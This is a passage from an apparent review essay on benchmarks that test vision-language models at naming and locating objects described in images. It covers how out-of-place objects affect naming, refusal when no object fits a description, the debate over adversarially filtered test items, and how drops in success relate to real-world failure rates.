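An easier first step would be to run a regression on the 3,000 existing perception items, with the number of distractors, the target's size, the number of intermediate objects and the task as predictors. This would work only if the collection has enough large targets in crowded photographs and small targets in sparse ones, and it could not rule out the effects of other differences between the photographs.

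### Replacing the laptop with a ham

RefBench-PRO's scales do not capture whether an object belongs in its scene. To test the effect of out-of-place objects, Merlo and colleagues built COOCO from COCO photographs that contain no people or animals and only one object of the target's category. They removed the target and used an image generator to paint in a new object of similar real-world size. The new object was either of the same category or of a different one with high, medium or low relatedness to the scene. They measured relatedness by comparing numerical representations of the object and scene labels, such as "ham" and "office". COOCO has 1,862 original photographs and 14,671 pictures with a painted-in object.

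Merlo and colleagues also added moderate or heavy noise to the target, to the rest of the picture (the context), or to the whole image. Unlike changing the object, adding noise corrupts the image without altering how the scene is arranged.

Each model received the coordinates of a region and had to name the object in it. A name counted as correct if its meaning was close enough to that of the label, so "SUV" was correct for a car but "bus" was not. Across six models with up to 7 billion parameters, accuracy without noise was about 80% for original objects and for new ones of the same category. It fell to about 50% for new objects with high relatedness and 40% for those with medium or low relatedness. The table gives the percentages for LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the smallest of the six models.

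| Noise | Original | Same category | High relatedness | Medium relatedness | Low relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 85.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 | 37.6 |
| Context, moderate | 88.9 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 38.7 | 37.3 |
| Context, heavy | 84.7 | 83.6 | 49.0 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| Target, moderate | 44.3 | 52.1 | 15.4 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Target, heavy | 22.8 | 22.2 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Whole picture, moderate | 47.4 | 58.2 | 24.2 | 15.2 | 9.7 |
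| Whole picture, heavy | 20.0 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

Most of the accuracy drop in pictures without noise has little to do with an object being out of place. Accuracy is 47.9 points lower for new objects with low relatedness to the scene than for new objects of the original category, but it already falls by 33.7 points when the new object belongs to a different category that suits the scene well. The original categories are everyday ones that models know from COCO. The replacements come from a much longer list, so they may be less familiar, harder to paint or harder to name exactly.

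That leaves a gap of 14.2 points between high and low relatedness. Even this comparison does not isolate relatedness, because Merlo and colleagues also considered similarity to the original object when they chose the highly related replacements.

A second collection, VISIONS, also supports an effect of about this size. It contains real photographs of indoor scenes, with no objects painted in, where someone had placed either a suitable or an unsuitable object. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B named 37.9% of the suitable objects and 22.7% of the unsuitable ones.

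### When models lean on the context

Merlo and colleagues conclude that context helps models name an object that suits the scene when noise obscures the object, and distracts them when the object is out of place. The evidence for distraction is weaker. If context distracts a model, obscuring the context should help it name out-of-place objects. Merlo and colleagues report that, across the six models, accuracy for objects with low relatedness rises as the context gets noisier. But LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B improves only from 37.6% to 37.7% with heavy noise, and its accuracy on unsuitable objects in VISIONS falls from 22.7% to 22.1%.

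The effect also appears small in a regression over all six models. The regression uses a different score, which measures how well the name matches both the image and the correct label. The coefficients imply that when relatedness is low, this score rises by only 0.002 for each standard deviation of noise in the context.

The evidence that context helps comes from tests in which the target is noisy. Under heavy target noise, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B still names 22.8% of the original objects but only 0.7% of those with low relatedness to the scene. A model that cannot make out the object on an office desk can guess "laptop" and often be right, but it is unlikely to guess "ham".

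However, the same model names 20.0% of the original objects when heavy noise covers the whole picture, so the clear context adds only 2.8 points. With fewer than 1,900 original photographs, that difference has a standard error of at least 1.3 points if we treat the two conditions as independent. The model may name most of that 20% by recognizing shapes that remain visible or by guessing common objects.

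Under moderate noise, a clear context lowers accuracy for out-of-place objects from 9.7% to 4.2%, as would happen if the model named what usually belongs there. But it also lowers accuracy for new objects of the same category, which it should have helped, from 58.2% to 52.1%. A noisy patch in an otherwise sharp picture may itself lower accuracy. The alternative score, across all six models, gives clearer evidence that context helps. Under heavy noise, scores for original and same-category objects were highest when only the target was noisy.

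Merlo and colleagues also found that correct names were closer in meaning to the scene's label when the target was noisy, which they interpret as a shift towards using the context. But a correct name must match the object's label, so its closeness to the scene is almost fixed for each picture. The average can rise mainly because the model still names objects typical of the scene correctly but starts to miss the others. This is consistent with guessing from context, but it would also happen if typical objects were easier to recognise through noise.

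The models seem to rely on context mostly when the target is hard to see. Attention weights control how much each part of the picture contributes to the answer. When the target was clearly visible, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B's attention weights were more concentrated on it if it did not suit the scene. This held even when the model named the target wrongly, so it does not appear to have overlooked the odd object.

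### Naming an object and finding one

COOCo tests naming, which is part of producing a referring expression, but not whether a model can find an object from a description. The model receives the target's location, and the original photographs contain no distractor of the target's category. Accuracy on COOCo therefore does not measure reference success, and the 14.2-point gap is not comparable to RefBench-PRO's declines.

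The results apply, with some caution, to a model acting as the speaker. If the model calls the ham a "laptop", its listener may look for a laptop elsewhere on the desk. The listener can still find the ham if the model adds "next to the keyboard", or by guessing what the model meant. To measure how much such errors harm communication, a tester would have to give the model's descriptions to a listener.

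A listener's task is different because the expression supplies the name. An out-of-place object, such as a ham in an office, could be easier to find than a typical one because it looks unlike the objects around it. It could also be harder to find if the model has learned which objects usually appear in certain places and draws its box around one of those instead. COOCo's naming scores do not favour either prediction. A direct test would put the same ham, at the same size, in a kitchen and in an office and ask the model to draw a box around "the ham". With the object and expression unchanged, unfamiliar categories and difficult names could not explain a difference in results between the two rooms.

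## GroundingME: scenes in which nothing fits the description

In most of the tests so far, the described object was somewhere in the scene. In ordinary life it may not be, because people misremember details and objects get moved or put away. Suppose someone asks for "the blue mug beside the laptop that has a spoon in it". The desk has two blue mugs, an empty one beside the laptop and one with a spoon in it beside the lamp. Each mug fits all but one detail, so the correct answer is that no object fits. A model that always draws a box will fail here, however accurately it perceives and outlines the mugs.

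The comprehension formula of Mao and colleagues shows how a capable listener can make this mistake. It divides by the sum over all regions, so the results always add up to 1. If the sentence has a probability of 0.002 for the empty mug, 0.001 for the other mug and almost zero for everything else, the listener gives the empty mug a probability of two-thirds. The sentence's probability might have been 0.2 if that mug had contained a spoon, but the division discards the absolute size of the probabilities. A listener needs a minimum standard of fit, or "no object" as an additional candidate, to be able to refuse. Listeners in the ball game could not refuse because they had to choose one of three balls.

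Here, a refusal is an answer that no object fits the description, and the refusal rate is the share of missing-target items on which a model refuses.

### How Li and colleagues made the items

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GroundingME*, collected 1,005 items in four categories.

| Category | Items | Source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fine differences | 204 | Similar objects differ in appearance, a component, visible text or state |
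| Spatial relations | 300 | The description depends on relative position or counting |
| Limited visibility | 300 | The target is partly hidden or tiny |
| Rejection | 201 | The description contains an error, so nothing fits it |

For most photographs, a program listed the object categories, and the detector Grounding DINO drew boxes around the objects. People drew the boxes for tiny objects in very high-resolution photographs. Gemini 2.5 Flash then described each boxed object, and annotators corrected the boxes and descriptions. They excluded categories with fewer than three objects in the photograph and objects that filled more than half of it. Half of the descriptions are at least 40 words long.

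Annotators create Rejection items by putting a false detail into a description. The false detail concerns appearance, components, text or state, the same four kinds of detail that distinguish targets in the fine-differences category. The descriptions in the two categories are also similar in structure, so it is useful to compare their scores.

### Scores by category

Li and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. The table gives selected results in percent. For Rejection, only a refusal counts as a success, and the other categories use Acc@0.5.

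| Model | Fine differences | Spatial relations | Limited visibility | Rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 69.6 | 49.7 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 45.1 |
| Seed-1.6-Vision | 59.8 | 58.7 | 42.7 | 1.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.0 | 47.3 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 52.9 | 42.0 | 29.3 | 0.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.5 | 40.3 | 23.7 | 3.0 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.8 | 34.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 20.7 |
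| Llama-4-Maverick | 18.1 | 22.3 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 13.0 |

Sixteen of the 25 models scored exactly 0% on Rejection, and the best score was 7.0%. All six Qwen3-VL models, ranging from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, scored 0%, so greater size did not help.

Qwen3-VL-32B found three-quarters of the targets in the fine-differences category but never refused, so poor visual perception is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the two tasks require different checks. A model can find the best match among similar objects by comparing them with one another and stopping when one fits better than the rest, but to refuse, it has to check each detail of the leading candidate against the image.

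### Whether the models had a chance to refuse

The prompt required the model to ensure that all details of the description were accurate, to give at most one box, and to refuse by outputting "null" in place of the coordinates if no object matched.

Li and colleagues also tried five prompts with two models. Qwen3-VL-8B's total accuracy averaged 31.4%, with a spread of 2.0 points, and Llama-Nemotron's averaged 10.1%, with a spread of 0.4. These figures do not show whether the wording affected refusals. Rejection items make up a fifth of the test, so a 10-point change in the refusal rate would move the total by only 2 points.

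Other tests suggest that a single model's refusal rate can vary greatly. Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, report that Qwen3-VL-235B refused 51.6% of the negative examples in FineCops-Ref. About a third of the negative examples they sampled for training name the wrong object, which is easier to notice than one false detail in a long description. The prompts probably differed too, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

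Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied the form of the question in *KnowDR-REC*. Their expressions identify people in photographs through outside knowledge, such as an award or a historical event. To make an expression false, they changed one fact in it or paired it with an unrelated photograph. When asked for a box, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew one for 97.1% of the false expressions. When asked instead whether the described person was in the image, it answered 79.4% of the questions correctly. Half of the expressions in that test were false, so it must have rejected at least 58.8% of the false ones, even if it accepted every true one. It evidently drew boxes for many expressions that it could recognise as false.

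The yes/no question did not help every model. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 54.8% on it, close to guessing, although it located 71.0% of the people who were present. Gemini 2.5 Pro located only 21.9%. A model can therefore be good at locating objects but poor at judging whether a description fits, or the reverse.

When models drew a box for a false expression, they often drew it around the target of the original, true expression. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did this in 61.9% of such cases. Jin and colleagues suspect that the models rely on memorised associations. A simpler explanation is that a description with one altered fact still fits the original target better than anything else in the scene, so a model that always picks the best match will choose that target.

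Li and colleagues give an example of this assumption. The description is of a child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the photograph shows a child in a short-sleeved white shirt and blue shorts. In one attempt, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B lists the differences and refuses. In another, it lists them again, suggests that the description may contain an error, and draws a box around the child. A helpful person might do the same in conversation, but refusal is the correct answer here because the prompt requires accuracy.

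People did much better on a sample of 100 items from the Rejection and fine-differences categories, deciding correctly in 91 cases whether to reject the description. The paper reports a precision of 88.24% and a recall of 93.75%, but these labels appear to be swapped. The sample had 51 Rejection items, and 45 out of 51 is 88.24%, so people probably rejected the description for 45 of those items and wrongly rejected it for 3 of the other 49. The items thus seem mostly fair, but people answered a question about rejection, which is easier than having to refuse when asked for a box.

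### A system that always refuses

A high refusal rate is easy to achieve. A program that ignores the image and always answers "nothing fits" scores 100% when the target is missing and 0% when it is present. Let a be the share of missing-target items in a test, R the refusal rate on those items and L the success rate on the rest. The total score is

total = (1 − a) × L + a × R

A program that always refuses scores a, the share of items in which nothing fits the description. In GroundingME, a is 20%, so this program would outrank 14 of the 25 models without locating a single object. In a test with equal numbers of items with and without a target, it would score 50%, the same as a model that finds every target and never refuses.

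The total therefore depends on a proportion that the test's designers chose, and a model can raise its refusal rate by refusing indiscriminately. A reader needs both L and R to tell whether a model has become better at spotting false descriptions or just draws boxes less often.

### Reasoning, selection and fine-tuning on GroundingME

As a first remedy, Li and colleagues switched on reasoning in seven models. All seven then refused some Rejection items, but none refused more than 9.5% of them. Qwen3-VL-32B refused the most, and its success on items with a target also rose, from 49.4% to 56.2%. Among those items, its score on spatial relations rose from 47.3% to 70.0%, but its score on fine differences fell from 75.0% to 65.7%.

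The second remedy was to generate 16 answers per item with the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B and have a judge choose the best-reasoned one through 15 pairwise comparisons. With the same model as judge, the refusal rate rose from 5.7% to 15.9%, and the success rate when a target was present rose from about 61% to 64%. Two text-only judges, given the reasoning but not the photograph, reached a refusal rate of 15.4%, so many of the correct refusals could be recognised from the written reasoning alone.

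For the third remedy, Li and colleagues altered RefCOCOg expressions so that they no longer fitted any object. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 30,000 examples, in five mixes of altered and original expressions. The table gives success rates in percent. The rates for GroundingME items with a target are derived from the published category scores.

| Altered to original expressions | RefCOCOg, target present | RefCOCOg, target missing | GroundingME, target present | GroundingME, target missing |
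|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88.2 | 30.5 | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 to 8 | 90.4 | 83.5 | 32.8 | 3.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 88.1 | 92.3 | 33.0 | 11.4 |
| 1 to 1 | 86.8 | 94.8 | 31.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 to 1 | 83.1 | 97.3 | 25.5 | 27.9 |

On RefCOCOg, with a mix of one altered expression for every eight originals, the model refuses 83.5% of false descriptions and locates targets slightly better. Little of this improvement carries over to GroundingME. With the mix that produces the highest refusal rate there, 27.9%, the model correctly refuses 56 more descriptions but misses 107 targets it previously found, so its total score falls from 31.0% to 26.0%.

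Over-refusal probably does not explain all of this loss. With the 1-to-8 mix, the model refuses only 3.5% of false descriptions, so it is unlikely to refuse many true ones, but its success when a target is present still falls by 6 points. Training on RefCOCOg's short expressions may have made the model worse at long descriptions. Fine-tuning on the original expressions alone would show how much of the loss comes from that training.

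### Reinforcement learning with forced refusals

Yang and colleagues looked for a way to teach refusal with less harm to localisation. They started from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model gives several answers to the same item and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. If all eight answers to a missing-target item are boxes, they all get a reward of 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that item.

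Their refusal-calibrated version makes three changes:

- If no answer in the group is a refusal, the program forces the model to produce one. It earns a reward of 1, so the model has something better than a box to learn from.
- When the target is present, a good box earns 1, a bad box 0 and a refusal −1. A bad guess is therefore better than an unjustified refusal.
- Missing-target items count only half as much in training, because refusing is easier to learn than locating.

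A second stage also rewards the model for explaining its refusal by naming the false detail and the true one. For the mug beside the laptop, it would have to mention that there is no spoon and that the mug is empty.

The training used 2,000 FineCops-Ref items, half of them with no target. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the FineCops-Ref test set, where items with a target outnumber items without one by three to one. The last column shows what the combined score would be if the two kinds were equally common.

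| Training | Refusal rate | Success, target present | Combined, 3 to 1 | Combined, 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 73.6 | 56.4 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.4 | 30.1 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 89.7 | 47.7 | 58.2 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 80.0 | 56.9 | 62.5 | 68.5 |
| Refusal-calibrated GRPO | 61.1 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 65.4 |

The new method raises the refusal rate by 55.8 points and lowers accuracy by 4.0 points when the target is present, a much better trade-off than ordinary fine-tuning. Which model is best depends on how often targets are missing, although Yang and colleagues write that a higher combined score marks a strictly superior model. The untrained model gives more correct answers overall than the new method if fewer than about 7% of requests describe a missing object, and plain GRPO does if more than about 40% do. The untrained model might therefore suit a household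 robot whose owner rarely asks for absent objects, unless fetching the wrong object is much worse than fetching nothing.

Most of the improvement over plain GRPO comes from giving missing-target items less weight. In the first stage, without this change, success when a target is present falls from 69.0% to 60.9% and the refusal rate rises from 59.5% to 74.5%. Removing the forced refusals lowers both rates by only about a point, probably because the untrained model already refuses 5.3% of the time, so about a third of groups of eight answers would contain a refusal by chance. Forced refusals may matter more for a model that never refuses.

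The method also worked on gRefCOCO, a dataset whose expressions can refer to several objects or none. The refusal rate on its three parts rose from 3–6% to 62–72% without further training. The fine-tuned model, which had refused 95.4% of FineCops-Ref's false descriptions, refused only 12.8% on gRefCOCO. A model can thus have a high refusal rate on one dataset because it has learned how that dataset's false descriptions were written.

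### Refusal and localisation in OpenRef and robotic scenes

*Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents OpenRef, which has 32,735 expressions for photographs that include drone views, darkness and bad weather. Models could do well at rejecting its false expressions while locating almost nothing. Mistral-3 scored 70.9 for rejection but only 5.9 for localisation, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.6 and 63.7.

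The rejection score is not a refusal rate, because it gives partial credit for hesitant mistakes. If a model draws boxes with confidences c₁, c₂ and so on, its score for the item is

(1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × …

A refusal scores 1, but a single wrong box with a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.7. On expressions with ordinal words such as "third", GLM-4.6V scored 41.4 although it refused only 17.4% of the false ones.

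Wu and Zhang also tested a remedy that needs no training. The model counts the objects that fit the description and, separately, draws boxes around them. If the count differs from the number of boxes, it looks again. With this check, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 32.8% to 90.8%, and its localisation score from 54.2 to 56.5. Three of the five models improved on both measures. GLM-4.6V located objects better but refused less often, while LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 refused more often but located objects less well.

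*VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares vision-language models with grounding experts, systems built specifically to locate objects. The paper's own system, VGE, combines the two by feeding Qwen3.5-9B's internal representation of the image and request into Grounding DINO, which draws the boxes. An item with one target scores 1 if the system draws only the correct box and two-thirds if it also draws one wrong box. The table gives average scores, in percent, over three wordings of each request.

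| System | Dataset | Refusal rate | Score with one target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECANTFormer, a grounding expert | Ref-ZOM | 82.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | gRefCOCO, test A | 27.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | gRefCOCO, test A | 89.4 | 73.9 |
| VGE | gRefCOCO, test A | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | RoboRefIt, test A | 63.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | RoboRefIt, test A | 96.1 | 91.9 |
| VGE | RoboRefIt, test A | 97.5 | 94.5 |

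RECANTFormer's 82.9% is less impressive when read with the score beside it. On gRefCOCO, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B brings the usual trade-off, raising refusal by 62 points and lowering success on single targets by 16.5 points. VGE loses only 6.4 points on single targets at a similar refusal rate.

On RoboRefIt, a dataset of robotic scenes, fine-tuning improves both refusal and localisation, so better refusal does not always make localisation worse. The results may differ from those on gRefCOCO because the model had more room to improve on RoboRefIt. Qwen3.5-9B already scored 90.4% on single targets in gRefCOCO before fine-tuning, so training could add little and any excess refusals lowered the score. On RoboRefIt it started at 79.0%, so gains in locating objects could outweigh the targets it wrongly refused.

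## What the tests have in common and what a drop can show

Almost every test so far has found a drop in success, but the tests changed different things, so the drops support different conclusions. The table compares nine of the tests. Its last column lists any model that wrote, placed or filtered items, and a dash marks a test without a comparable human score.

| Test | What changed | What stayed fixed | Answer | Human score | Models behind the items |
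|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball game | Positions of the balls, choice of target | Room, both viewpoints, number of balls | One of three balls | Yes, as speakers and listeners | Policy trained on GPT-4o's failures |
| Director task with people | Whether the hidden object fits the phrase | Rack, phrase, visible objects | Moving an object | Yes | None |
| Director task with models | Hidden alternative, or whose left and right counts | Type of grid | Name of a cell | – | None |
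| Ref-Adv (2020) | Target and expression | Photograph, most of the words | One of the marked boxes | Yes, 100 items per set | None |
| Cops-Ref | Added photographs | Target, its photograph, expression | One of the marked boxes | – | None |
| Ref-Adv (2026), compared with RefCOCO | Photographs, targets, expressions | Only the task | Box or numbered region | Yes, on part of the set | GPT-4o wrote about 80% of expressions |
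| RefBench-PRO, easy and hard levels | Distractors, target size or intermediate objects, and the photographs | Collection and scoring | Box | – | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Grounding DINO |
| COOCo | One object | Rest of the photograph | Name | – | Image generator |
| GroundingME, Rejection | A false detail in the description | Style of description | Box or refusal | Yes, 100 items, yes/no question | Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted descriptions |

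### What each design can show

When two scenes differ only in their arrangement, any difference in success beyond sampling error must come from the arrangement. The ball game comes closest to this, because each pair of scenes shares a room and two viewpoints. But the policy chose the target as well as the positions, so the drop in success combines the effects of both choices. Picking the target at random after the policy has placed the balls would separate them.

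Comparing scores on two benchmarks cannot isolate the cause of a drop. In GroundingME, half of the targets cover no more than 1% of the picture, and a typical photograph has about seven objects of the target's category. The descriptions are also several times longer than those in RefCOCOg. Any of these differences could lower a model's score. Li and colleagues also contrast their image sizes of 1,500 to 7,680 pixels with a range of 83 to 610 for the RefCOCO datasets, but Dong and colleagues list that range as the size of objects, so Li and colleagues are probably comparing pictures with objects. Comparing benchmarks does show that a model that scores 90% on one may not do so on another. That may be enough for choosing a model, but repairing one requires knowing what caused the drop.

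A human baseline helps to separate hard scenes from weaknesses of models. The simplest calculation subtracts the human drop from the model's:

excess drop = (p_model − q_model) − (p_human − q_human)

From Ref-Easy to Ref-Adv (2020), the excess drop is 13 points for ViLBERT and 24 for MattNet. In the ball game, it is −1.4 points for the GPT-4o pair, so those scenes give no sign of a weakness specific to GPT-4o. The calculation can mislead when people succeed almost every time, because a scene can become harder for them without causing errors. Besides errors, Keysar and colleagues measured how long people took and where they looked.

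Testing speaker and listener separately shows which of them fails. Tang and colleagues paired each model with people, so a low score in a mixed pair suggests that the model is at fault. They also note that the listeners Ferret and Groma did about as well as people when GPT-4o or LLaVA wrote the description. If a person does no better than a model with the same description, the description probably contains too little information, and the speaker is at fault. A score for two copies of one model does not show whether the speaker or the listener failed.

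To interpret tests that remove part of the expression, one must also distinguish the information that is enough for the task from the information a system uses. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about visual reasoning, that a mechanism can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. Cirik and colleagues retrained their systems on shortened expressions, so their results mainly show what information is enough for the task.

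### The dispute over adversarially built tests

Adversarial filtering selects hard test items. People or programs produce candidates, and the tester keeps those that a chosen model, the adversary, gets wrong. Researchers debated this method in 2021, mainly for tests of text.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Their first concern is that it can distort how models rank. It discards items that only a rival model would fail, so the rival can outscore the model used to select the items by making different errors rather than fewer.

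The error correlations that Sato and colleagues measured suggest how large this effect could be on the public subset of Ref-Adv. Suppose a tester kept only the items that one of their three Qwen3.5 models fails. That model would score 0%. Among models with the same accuracy on the full subset, another from its family would score about 23%, and one from a different family about 33%.

Bowman and Dahl's second concern is that filtering can reduce coverage by removing examples that test skills the adversary already has. If the adversary handles negation correctly, for example, few expressions with "not" will remain, and a later model that ignores the word will score almost as well as if it didn't.

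In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested these concerns with 18 adversaries and four sets of text questions. They used AFLite, which trains many small classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the items. If enough classifiers predict an item's label correctly, AFLite removes the item as too easy, repeating this until few easy items are left.

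On MNLI, a set of questions with three possible answers, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, while guessing would give 33%. The scores were then so close together that a few items could change the order of the models, and the ranking did depend on the choice of adversary. Models that shared a pretrained base with the adversary usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

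Filtering also favoured items that human annotators disagreed on. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. The same uncertainty applies to the roughly 250 Ref-Adv items that every model in FORUM's Qwen3.6 trio got wrong.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) defend adversarial tests in *Dynabench*. On their website, people write examples to fool a current model, and other people check that the examples are fair. Kiela and colleagues argue that fixed tests saturate quickly and miss failures. Models that scored above 90% on two standard sets of inference questions could not exceed 50% on later rounds of ANLI, which people wrote to fool earlier models. Kiela and colleagues also consider the worst case more important than the average for critical systems that deal with people.

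They accept that the examples may be unnatural and may depend too much on the model that people were trying to fool. They suggest using several models as adversaries, adding naturally collected data, and keeping old rounds and good fixed tests to reduce these problems. Phang and colleagues agree that using several adversaries might make the rankings fairer. They don't agree that it would resolve the disputed labels, which appeared with every adversary.

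The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Bowman and Dahl would welcome occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find valid failures of each system, as long as an ordinary test remains. They also agree that harder tests are needed. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand items, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

The main disagreement is therefore over how to use the scores. Phang and colleagues' results are good evidence that items chosen to defeat one model do not rank other models reliably. They are much weaker evidence against using such items to find failures, which is what Kiela and colleagues mainly want.

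Work from 2025 and 2026 answers parts of the question, though not for referring expressions. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) generates tests of whether models write secure code. A second set of 40 test scenarios, built with entirely different models, produced a similar ranking to the first, with a rank correlation above 0.9. The models that built each set had no systematic advantage on it. This is reassuring about using models to help write a test, but it leaves open whether selecting items because a model fails them biases the results.

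GPT-4o wrote most of the expressions in Ref-Adv (2026) and ranked first on it, which suggests that models might have an advantage on tests they helped write. However, the two Gemini 2.5 models ranked only in the middle on GroundingME, even though one of them had drafted its descriptions. People rewrote those drafts, which may have removed any advantage.

*LLMEval-Fair* (2025) supports the criticism of fixed tests. Its rankings, based on a changing private question bank, correlated at only about 0.65 to 0.72 with those from two fixed public tests. Models could also fill in missing parts of the public questions much more often than of the private ones, which suggests they had seen the public questions in training. But the tests contain different questions, which could explain some of the differences in ranking.

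*Benchmark^2* (2026) evaluates 15 benchmarks with 11 models. It flags items that stronger models fail and weaker ones pass, because these items may be faulty. Selecting items by quality measures gave comparable results with 35% of the data. A similar method could produce a short, demanding test of referring expressions without choosing items based on one model's failures.

### Comparing people and models fairly

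A model that fails where people succeed may lack an ability, or the test may keep it from showing that ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does in a test. For example, babies drop toys as if they did not expect them to fall, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float. They evidently know something about gravity and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

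To make comparisons fairer, Firestone recommends giving models human limits, giving people the limits of models, and adapting the task to each. In one experiment he describes, people had to label strange patterns from a list of words available to a neural network. They agreed with the network's odd choices more often than chance.

Similarly, the gap between human and model scores in GroundingME would be easier to interpret if people had to give a box or "null", as the models did.

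Adapting the task can mean using different pictures. People recognise a small crop of a photograph until it shrinks to a critical size, and then they abruptly fail. Networks declined gradually on the same crops but failed abruptly on crops selected for them. In the ball game, training a second policy on the failures of human pairs would show whether people have weaknesses that GPT-4o does not share.

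A failure that persists after such adjustments is better evidence of a missing ability. In the Director task, for example, hidden alternatives still caused many errors when a written grid replaced the picture.

The human baseline also needs scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Li and colleagues write that humans "effortlessly" recognise when nothing fits a description, but the people they tested misjudged 9 of 100 items. On another sample of 50 items, their annotators agreed with an average kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

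### Why a small drop does not prove robustness

Apart from sampling error, the drop that an adversary causes is a lower bound on the worst possible drop. If the search for bad scenes was weak, worse scenes may exist. Imagine a model that finds the right mug in all but one in 1,000 possible arrangements of a desk. The probability that n random arrangements include at least one that defeats it is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

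If 1 in 1,000 arrangements makes a system fail, random sampling has about a 10% chance of finding a failure in 100 arrangements and a 95% chance in 3,000. A policy trained to choose arrangements should need fewer attempts, but only if its training worked. A tester could check this by running the search on a system with a known flaw, such as a listener that always takes "left" to mean its own left. If the search misses that flaw, its failure to defeat another system is weak evidence that the other system is robust.

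A drop can also be small, and hard to detect, because success was already close to chance. In the ball game, the LLaVA pair succeeded in 44.7% of random scenes, while uniform guessing gives 33.3%. Unless the policy exploited a bias in a pair's guesses, the LLaVA pair could lose at most 11.4 points and the human pair at most 56.9. The LLaVA pair lost 2.5 points, or 22% of what it could lose, and the human pair lost 5.3 points, or 9%. The loss of 2.5 points is within sampling error, so the LLaVA pair may have lost nothing.

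### Why a large drop is not a failure rate in use

A drop of 30 points does not mean that a robot will fail on 30% of requests, because the failure rate also depends on how often it encounters hard scenes. Let f be the share of requests that involve a hard scene, with p and q as the success rates in ordinary and hard scenes. Then

failure rate in use = (1 − f)(1 − p) + f(1 − q) = (1 − p) + f(p − q)

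The effect of the drop, p − q, is proportional to f, the share of requests that involve hard scenes. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical robots that fetch mugs, one in a home and one in a canteen. Hard scenes, where a near-match stands next to the target, make up 2% of requests in the home and 40% in the canteen.

| | Failures in ordinary scenes | Failures in hard scenes | Drop | Failures in the home | Failures in the canteen |
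|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 5% | 35% | 30 points | 5.6% | 17% |
| Robot B | 8% | 18% | 10 points | 8.2% | 12% |

Robot A's drop is three times Robot B's, but Robot A is better for the home. Robot B is better for the canteen, and the two are equally good when hard scenes make up 15% of requests. A buyer who knew only the drops would choose Robot B for both places.

None of the nine tests measures f, and their easier conditions are not samples of everyday use. For example, every RefCOCO photograph contains at least two objects of the same category. To estimate f, someone would have to record requests where the system will be used and count how many involve a near-match, an opposite viewpoint or a missing object.

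q must also be measured on a fair sample of hard scenes. If a tester keeps only scenes that a model failed, q is 0 for that model by construction, and the formula greatly overstates its failure rate.

An average can also hide how failures are distributed. A household with two identical mugs beside its laptop may see the same failure every morning, while most never see it. When a single error could injure someone, the worst case may matter more than the average, as Kiela and colleagues argue, even if f is tiny.

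### What a report of such a test should state

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists general reasons why benchmark scores mislead, including leaked test data, selective reporting, wrong labels and the choice of metric. The tests of arranged scenes suggest a more specific list. A report should state:

- What changed between the conditions, and what else changed with it. RefBench-PRO's decline for crowding may partly be an effect of target size.
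- The success rate in each condition and the rate expected from guessing, with the drop in percentage points. RefBench-PRO leaves the unit of its declines unclear.
- The number of items at each level of difficulty and the uncertainty of each result. The public subset of Ref-Adv has too few crowded photographs to measure the effect of crowding precisely.
- The exact prompt for each condition. Prunty and colleagues print two different prompts for the Director task, and the listener's prompt in the ball game contains an error.
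- The answer format and the treatment of unusable answers. POVBench's results count answers on the wrong coordinate scale as errors but leave out some other unusable answers.
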